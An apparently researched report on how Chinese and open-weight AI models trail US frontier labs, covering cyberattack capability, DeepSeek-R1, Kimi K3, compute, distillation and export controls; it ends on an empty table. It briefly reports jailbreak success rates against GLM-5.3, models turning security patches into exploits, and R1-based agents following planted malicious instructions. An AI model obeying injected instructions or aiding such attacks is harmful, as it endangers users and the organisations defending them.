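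The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Anthropic chose the members, and firms with strong security teams might have improved faster anyway. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent, or about 12 extra flaws per firm each month on the same base. The study counted disclosures rather than fixes, so it doesn't show how many of these flaws had been fixed by the time GLM-5.3's weights were released.

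A security fix protects users only once they install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release, after the fixes became public but before users had received them. When a defender finds a flaw during the head start, publishing the fix can therefore make that flaw more dangerous for a short time. The NCSC now advises organizations to patch within hours instead of days.

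### Do open-weight models help defenders too?

Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as a tool for defense. It gave selected security partners early access during the two-week delay and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Z.ai, its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The two-week head start is much shorter than the months that Glasswing members had, but anyone can use the model afterward, including organizations that Anthropic and OpenAI would not admit.

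In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Safeguards prevented American frontier models from helping with the investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more.

Low prices also make wide use more likely. One full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the prices AISI used. A small company that can't afford regular security tests by human experts might be able to pay for tests by these models, but attackers can use them at the same low prices.

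Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Nobody has to approve or test an attacker's new tool, while a hospital must keep its equipment running as it replaces software. Getting the same model on the same day therefore helps the attacker more at first, even if defenders eventually gain as much from it.

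Open-weight models also offer little resistance to misuse. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, and Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard that fails or ban the customer who defeated it, but nobody can do either when the model runs on an attacker's own computers.

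So far, most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). This is some evidence against the fear that each open-weight release immediately arms criminals. But many of the documented cases come from AI companies that monitor their own customers, and no company can monitor a model that runs privately, so the records probably undercount criminal use of open-weight models.

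## What did DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 show about catching up?

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. Many commentators had reached the same conclusion in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Both models were real advances. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. But both times, American companies moved further ahead within about ten weeks.

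### What R1 matched

DeepSeek released R1's weights on January 20, 2025, under a license that allowed commercial use. R1 was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1 from the month before. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two:

| Benchmark | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
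| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 equaled o1 in mathematics and on one software test but was much worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1 was worse than V3, its earlier chat model, at calling software tools and producing output in a fixed format. R1 also trailed o1 on broader measures. On the ECI, it matched only o1-mini, which was then 130 days old. On SemiAnalysis' composite of reasoning benchmarks, it scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's first reasoning model, from September 2024.

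DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, which has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, had it write several answers to each, and adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely. This technique, called reinforcement learning, raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 71 percent without any worked examples.

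The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the improved model to write about 600,000 more solutions, trained the base model on these and on 200,000 examples of other tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

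### What the $6 million paid for

The famous $5.576 million figure is the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases it on 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time, and also salaries and R1's reasoning training. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000.

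The figure was true but narrow, and it was a mistake to compare it with the total budgets of American companies. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* likens this to comparing what one company spends on apples with what another spends on food. American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models, according to 80,000 Hours, so the like-for-like difference was perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that even this difference was no surprise. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling by a factor of about four each year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained about a year before the essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which Amodei counted as another factor of two. On that trend, V3 would have cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet.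 If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, one-eighth is about $2.5 million to $6 million, and DeepSeek's figure is near the top of that range.

Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost. But he accepted DeepSeek's figure and disputed only that it was extraordinary.

R1 was also cheap to use. Epoch AI concluded in January 2025 that R1 rivaled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. That is close to the ratio of their prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. But prices include profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how much more efficient DeepSeek was.

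### The market shock and the months after it

On January 27, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing power, developers would buy fewer chips. But developers didn't cut back. More than a year later, the largest technology companies had increased their AI investment and could spend over $1 trillion in 2027, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

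V3 had come out in December without causing a similar panic, although most of the training cost was already public. Thezvi attributes the different reaction partly to DeepSeek's free app, which let users read the model's reasoning while OpenAI hid o1's. Timing mattered too, because R1 came out just before a series of American releases. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days later. According to Epoch AI, the ECI record rose from 142.7 when R1 came out to 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and 147.1 with o3 in April.

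DeepSeek released its update, R1-0528, on May 28. DeepSeek reported that the update raised R1's score on the 2025 AIME from 70 to 87.5 percent. On SemiAnalysis' composite, R1 finally reached the level of OpenAI's first reasoning model, eight and a half months after that model's release. OpenAI had released a newer reasoning model, o3, six weeks before R1-0528.

In September 2025, CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 against four American models. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek had also lost its price advantage over at least one American model, which performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average. The commerce secretary's accompanying statement that "American AI dominates"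 is political, but the American lead in these results is consistent with the ECI record.

SemiAnalysis claims that no one actually used R1 for economically valuable work. This is hard to believe literally, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, according to NIST, and at least some of those users probably had paid work in mind. But many people download a model only to try it, and it is plausible that few used R1 for paid work. The paid work that grew fastest after R1 was coding by agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools, and R1 was poor at using tools. DeepSeek's models were also risky to use as agents. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

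Companies used later Chinese models commercially. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work, according to Gordon. By the time K3 came out, Chinese open-weight models were therefore more serious commercial rivals than R1 had been.

### Kimi K3's release

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 but at first offered it only through its own service. It released the weights on July 27, as promised, as a 1.56-terabyte download. The license is stricter than R1's. Any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to K3 as a cloud service, and that threshold covers almost every cloud platform that resells models, according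 to Interconnected.

K3 was also not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 but only $4.40 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that completing a task cost almost as much with K3 ($0.94) as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04).

Early rankings placed Kimi K3 near the top. It ranked first for building web interfaces on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. K3 scored 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Launches Kimi K3*, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI."

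Moonshot AI itself wrote in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance and that users would notice the difference.

The market reaction to K3 was much smaller than the reaction to R1 in 2025. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4 percent on July 17, and Nvidia fell 1.2 percent, according to International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, fell 28 and 16 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. Technology stocks were already falling across Asia, so K3 can't explain all of these losses. But K3's closest competitors fell the most, which suggests that investors thought it threatened other followers at least as much as it threatened the American leaders.

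### What independent tests found

Moonshot's announcement of K3 listed 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and the list included no cyber tests and little advanced mathematics. K3 turned out to be weak in both. UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39 percent of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

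Some of K3's wins over Fable 5 are also partly due to Anthropic's safeguards, which pass restricted requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. K3 scored 42 on the programming test SWE-Marathon and Fable 5 scored 35, but Moonshot AI disclosed in the notes published with the weights that the safeguards intervened on 35 percent of Fable 5's tasks. In the same notes, Moonshot AI corrected Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

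Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 finished behind only Fable 5 on a private test of long office tasks, although it took about two and a half times as long per task. Because the test was private, Moonshot must have done more than tune the model to known questions. K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' composite, but SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of Anthropic's software around the model.

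Estimates of K3's lag depended on the index. Scaling01 put it at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, based on a preliminary, unofficial ECI score of 155.5. In Epoch AI's September data, K3 scored 157.3, which was 5.2 points below Fable 5. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that gap is about four and a half months. Thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

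By those estimates, K3 trailed American models by less than Chinese models usually had, though other Chinese models had come about as close before. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

### Why followers look closest on release day

If a follower releases a model every four months, and each one matches a closed model four months old at the time, the lag is four months on release day, grows to almost eight just before the next release, and averages six. Anyone who measures the lag only when a new model comes out will get four months each time and miss the growth between releases.

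A release also closes several gaps at once, because the follower publishes months of work in one day. With R1, DeepSeek offered a strong reasoning model, visible reasoning, a free app and low prices within days. K3 cut the open-weight gap on the Artificial Analysis index from nine points to three. Observers who mistake such a jump for the follower's normal rate of progress will expect it to overtake the leader soon.

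The leading developers then released their next models. The ECI record stood for another 70 days after R1, until Gemini 2.5 Pro broke it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out 36 and 38 days after K3's weights. Astra widened K3's gap on the ECI from about five points in July to almost nine, although the scores come from slightly different editions of the index. In November, Anthropic likewise followed Kimi K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.2.

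Release dates may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. According to thezvi, DeepSeek shipped R1 as soon as it could, with known faults that it fixed only in May. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, 142 days before Moonshot announced K3. SemiAnalysis replies that such delays are not new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. That is a good reason to doubt that followers now catch up faster because leaders wait longer to release their models.

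### What would have shown a permanent catch-up?

Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Kimi K3 caught up for good on a broad index, because neither set a record or stayed level with the leader after the leader's next release. Only American companies held the ECI record from March 2023 to September 2026. K3 did rank first for web interfaces, but that lead covered only one kind of work.

A steadily shrinking lag would be weaker evidence, since the follower could still be behind. SemiAnalysis reports that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. They needed eight and a half months to match the first closed reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agentic era. But GPT-5.2, released about two weeks after Opus 4.5, did better on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Measured against GPT-5.2,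 the catch-up time fell by less than a third. With only three eras to compare, the halving could easily result from SemiAnalysis's choice of models.

Whether Chinese models are forecast to overtake American ones also depends on the index. Scaling01 extended the July 2026 trends and projected that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Scaling01 trusts the ECI more because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

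On the same ECI trends, Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced that model. It may have got there sooner, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was on par with the newer Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index by November 4, less than seven months after that announcement. But that index comes from Artificial Analysis, whose main index had already shown K3 closer to the frontier than the ECI did, so an ECI score for K3.1 Pro would test the forecast better.

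## Why do followers catch up, and what could widen the gap?

American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only about half a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. It credits distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, with recovering about six and a half of those months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Evaluators have measured the remaining lag, but the 13 months and distillation's share of them are modeled estimates that depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to improve.

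### What is a sixteenfold advantage worth?

The 13 months are easiest to check in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that both countries know the same methods, and that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. A follower with 1/R of the leader's computing power is then where the leader was when it had 1/R of today's effective compute:

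lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln g

A ratio of 16 and a lag of 13 months give g = 16^(12/13), or about thirteenfold growth a year. This agrees with older Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives 12- to 15-fold growth. At thirteenfold growth, each doubling of the leader's advantage adds three and a quarter months to the lag.

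The table shows the lag in months for other ratios and growth rates, without any distillation.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 5 times the compute | 10 times | 16 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3-fold | 10 | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| 13-fold | 8 | 11 | 13 | 22 |
| 90-fold | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

The first row comes from another IFP publication, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the American compute advantage at 10 times and the lead at about eight months, and adds that countering distillation could extend the lead by about seven more. A tenfold advantage would then be worth 15 months, which implies growth of only 6.3-fold a year. The same institute's figures therefore imply two growth rates that differ by a factor of two. The seven-month figure is "a US industry estimate," and American developers have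 an interest in blaming distillation.

The last row assumes that the compute needed to reach a known level falls much faster than threefold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for this, and a commenter on it thinks a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score is reasonable. If the yearly fall is twentyfold and compute grows four and a half times a year, a sixteenfold compute advantage lasts only seven months. That is close to the observed lag, so there would be almost nothing left to explain by distillation. But the costs of reaching a benchmark score already include savings from distillation, so this row partly counts those savings twice. The commenter also thinks that these figures overstate progress in methods, but that threefold is too low.

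The ratio of US to Chinese compute is just as uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has only about five times as much compute as China, and argues that what matters is how much a single project can use. It estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

ChinaTalk adds two months to the observed lag because American companies hold back their best models for longer. If the true lag is 8.5 months, distillation and all other channels combined have to account for only 4.5 of IFP's 13 months.

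### How methods and people spread

The formula assumes that followers learn new methods as soon as the leader does. If methods improve threefold a year, the lag grows by a little over a month when they reach followers three months late, and by about five months when they reach them a year late. Published research and researchers who change employers therefore help followers a great deal, though IFP's estimate doesn't list them separately.

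In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. He doubts that inventing better methods favors followers, since many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. Those companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

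Followers can copy advances quickly. Academics came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although they knew only the outline of its design. Their system scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

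Methods and staff move in both directions, and the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too. A follower that understands a new method on the day it is released still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve its own models.

Followers can skip some of the search for what works. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, many of which fail, and a release by the leader shows everyone else which direction was worth pursuing. Followers can also pay less for training data and tasks. According to ChinaTalk, frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and for the simulated tasks they use in reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so followers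 also have to search for themselves.

### How much does distillation add?

American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Reinforcement learning finds solutions by trial and error, and distillation lets a follower collect those solutions without repeating the failed attempts.

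80,000 Hours compares IFP's estimated effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The factor of four follows from the formula, since halving a 13-month lag means reducing the effective ratio from 16 to its square root, 4.

Ho also concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both rely on the same experiments, in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1. To reach the same score without distillation, a model would have needed several times more initial training for GPQA Diamond, a science test, but orders of magnitude more for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Smaller distilled models retained less of R1's performance. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1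 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

Broader evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect.

Some specialists think even these estimates give distillation too much credit. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distillation mainly gives a model a good starting point for reasoning and is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. A follower still needs to run its own reinforcement learning to get most of the gains. Chan, in testimony to the House of Representatives' committee on China, pointed to Chinese companies' own efficiency improvements. If they are right, cutting off distillation would delay Chinese companies by less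 than six and a half months.

### Allegations and answers

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, uses the term "adversarial distillation" to mean extracting a model's abilities on a large scale through unauthorized access, for example by using false identities or accounts that evade geographic blocks. Developers also distill legitimately, from their own models or, with permission, from other developers' models.

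In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. Toner (2026) told the Senate that this involved 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million, many of them about software engineering and long tasks.

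OpenAI has made similar accusations. It reported that Chinese actors had tried to use ChatGPT's models to recreate its entire training process, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to press reports summarized by Fudan University.

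These numbers are large enough to matter. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 used about 4 billion tokens, while 180 million messages to Claude would yield 1.8 trillion at 10,000 tokens each, an assumption Ho takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert. But Anthropic can count only what left its servers. It can't see how much was used in training or how much the training helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged the likely impact of the February campaigns to be very mixed. Much distillation just uses a good model to clean up existing data.

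In a more specific claim about Kimi K3, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and acquiring embargoed Nvidia chips, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Moonshot answered that the 37 days between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and K3 were too short for distillation, according to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. That is a reasonable defense against the charge of copying Fable 5, at least for most of K3's training, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models. Beijing accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation.

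The accusations don't cover every Chinese developer. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objects to blaming a whole country when only three companies had been accused at the time. In July 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, banned its researchers from distilling other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes a less flattering explanation, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

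Zhang also acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind, though he didn't say by how many months. His admission is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because he had no reason to exaggerate his own company's difficulties.

### American chips in Chinese hands

Export controls affect the lag by changing how much more computing power the United States and its allies have than China. According to Fist and colleagues, the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but China's access to foreign chips reduces that advantage to about tenfold. At thirteenfold growth a year, a hundredfold advantage would produce almost 11 months more lag than a tenfold one. Access to chips could therefore matter more than distillation.

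Smuggling is probably not China's largest source of computing power, though it gets the most attention. As of May 2025, the highest estimates of smuggled chips were typically in the tens of thousands. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) contrasts these with chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced illicitly, which were older in design but gave China as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100s.

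Since then, renting has become the main way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's best chips, according to 80,000 Hours. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling them these chips but let them rent the chips abroad, which they did mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to 300 rented servers over the internet could have taken months. In 2026 Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits.

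The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek named its training chips in its report on V3 but not in its report on V4. These claims come from a government that wants to defend its export controls, but DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers.

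### Could the lag grow to nine months?

In autumn 2026, both channels narrowed. After a scandal involving Nvidia, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip rental, which left data centers in Asia with spare capacity. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware, which collected these reports, suggested that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine.

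American developers have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and the new measures might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

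Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, followers may not need the reasoning. As ChinaTalk points out, customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and a follower can check that code by running tests.

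The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Tom's Hardware gives no calculation for it. As a rough check, IFP's model implies that the lag would grow from six and a half months to nine if Chinese companies lost either about 40 percent of their computing power or about 40 percent of what they gain from distillation, and either loss is plausible.

Any effect on the lag would take time to appear, though, because a follower can't fall behind by more than a month each month. If the new defenses had ended distillation completely at the beginning of October, they could have added at most about two months to the lag by early December. Models released that autumn also benefited from data their developers had collected earlier. It is therefore too early to tell from Kimi K3.1 Pro's small lag in November or Z.ai's delays whether the restrictions have worked.

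Longer safety testing by American companies could also slow followers. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distill them. The published lag might shrink, but the gap between the best internal models might not, and could even widen, according to ChinaTalk. Stolen weights, by contrast, could erase most of a lead at once.

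### Forecasts in both directions

Published forecasts of the gap disagree mainly because they assume different policies.

| Forecast | Expected gap | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 3–6 months through 2028 | The US keeps about five times China's compute |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Little narrowing for 2–3 years | Export controls hold and Chinese chip production grows slowly |
| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | Limits on chip rental and distillation continue |
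| Anthropic | 12–24 months | The US closes off both chips and distillation |
| Fist and colleagues | More than 2 years at best | Stricter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and distillation |
| Mozilla's trends, extended | Open-weight models overtake in mid-2027 | Both trends continue unchanged |

Anthropic uses its forecast to argue for tighter controls, but the number is plausible under IFP's model. In that model, a sixteenfold advantage without distillation gives a lead of 13 months, and a hundredfold advantage gives one of 22 months.

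The prediction that open-weight models will overtake closed ones is a calculation from Mozilla's September report. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task they can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. If the doubling time for closed models were 4.5 months instead, they would not catch up until early 2029. A small error in the estimated doubling times therefore matters more to the prediction than the estimate of the current gap.

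Diminishing returns are another argument for convergence. MIT IDE (2026) summarizes research that compared a model whose training budget grows exponentially with one that always costs $1,000 to train. The better-funded model pulls ahead at first, but each extra dollar buys a smaller improvement, while cheaper computing and better methods keep improving the $1,000 model. The difference in their prediction errors eventually shrinks.

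However, only the gap in scores shrinks. The ratio between the two budgets keeps growing, so by the formula above the model with the smaller budget falls further behind in months even as its errors approach the leader's. For a customer with ordinary tasks, the shrinking score gap may matter most. It is less reassuring for someone who fears a capability that appears only at the frontier, because followers would take longer and longer to reach it.

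China could also narrow the compute ratio itself. Huawei now links 384 of its chips into a single system with its own networking technology, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Data moves between the chips at less than half the speed of Nvidia's equivalent, but the difference used to be more than tenfold. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Memory is a harder problem. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese-made memory went into only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026, and that the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

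The AI Futures Project argues that China could catch up without matching American chip production by concentrating its chips in one project, because American chips are spread among several competing companies. If China has a fifth as much compute as the United States, and the two countries together hold nearly all of the world's supply, a project that used all of China's compute would have slightly more than an American company with 15 percent of the world's supply. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have to hand over chips that they now use to compete with one another.

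Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is much less certain about later years, when China may make more of its own chips. He also warns that leaders could use their best models to speed up their research, which would let the gap grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

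## Has a capability lead become a lasting market advantage?

A capability lead becomes a lasting market advantage if the company keeps its customers and profit margins after rivals match the model that attracted them. High sales during the lead don't prove a lasting advantage, because even a short monopoly can earn a lot. The two best cases are OpenAI after GPT-4 and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI had more business customers than Anthropic for two years after Anthropic matched GPT-4, and Anthropic's existing customers now spend far more than they did a year ago. But both companies kept releasing better models, so neither case shows what happens to a leader that stops improving.

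Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies are legally liable for false statements in these filings, although auditors normally examine only the full-year figures.

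Most earlier figures were run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, but its actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Both numbers can be right because sales were growing quickly, but treating the run rate as 2025 revenue would overstate that revenue by roughly a factor of two.

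### OpenAI after GPT-4

Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the ECI in early 2024, but Anthropic didn't pass OpenAI in business customers until April 2026, according to Ramp data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The data cover only payments by clients of Ramp, a corporate card provider, and the comparison counts customers rather than how much each one spends.

Those two years may not show that OpenAI's market advantage outlasted its capability lead, because OpenAI was rarely behind for long and its customers seldom had a much better model to switch to. OpenAI also lost its lead in business customers while it ranked first on the ECI, so having the best model overall did not protect that lead.

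It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its margins, because it has not published accounts like Anthropic's. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 percent in July 2026. A company without close competitors would have little reason to cut a price that much. But if OpenAI's costs had fallen as much, its margin might not have shrunk.

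### Anthropic grew fastest while it was behind

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. The table shows Anthropic's revenue and the company that led the ECI in each quarter. The revenue figures come from press accounts of the filings, and some quarterly figures were calculated by subtraction.

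| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Leader on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
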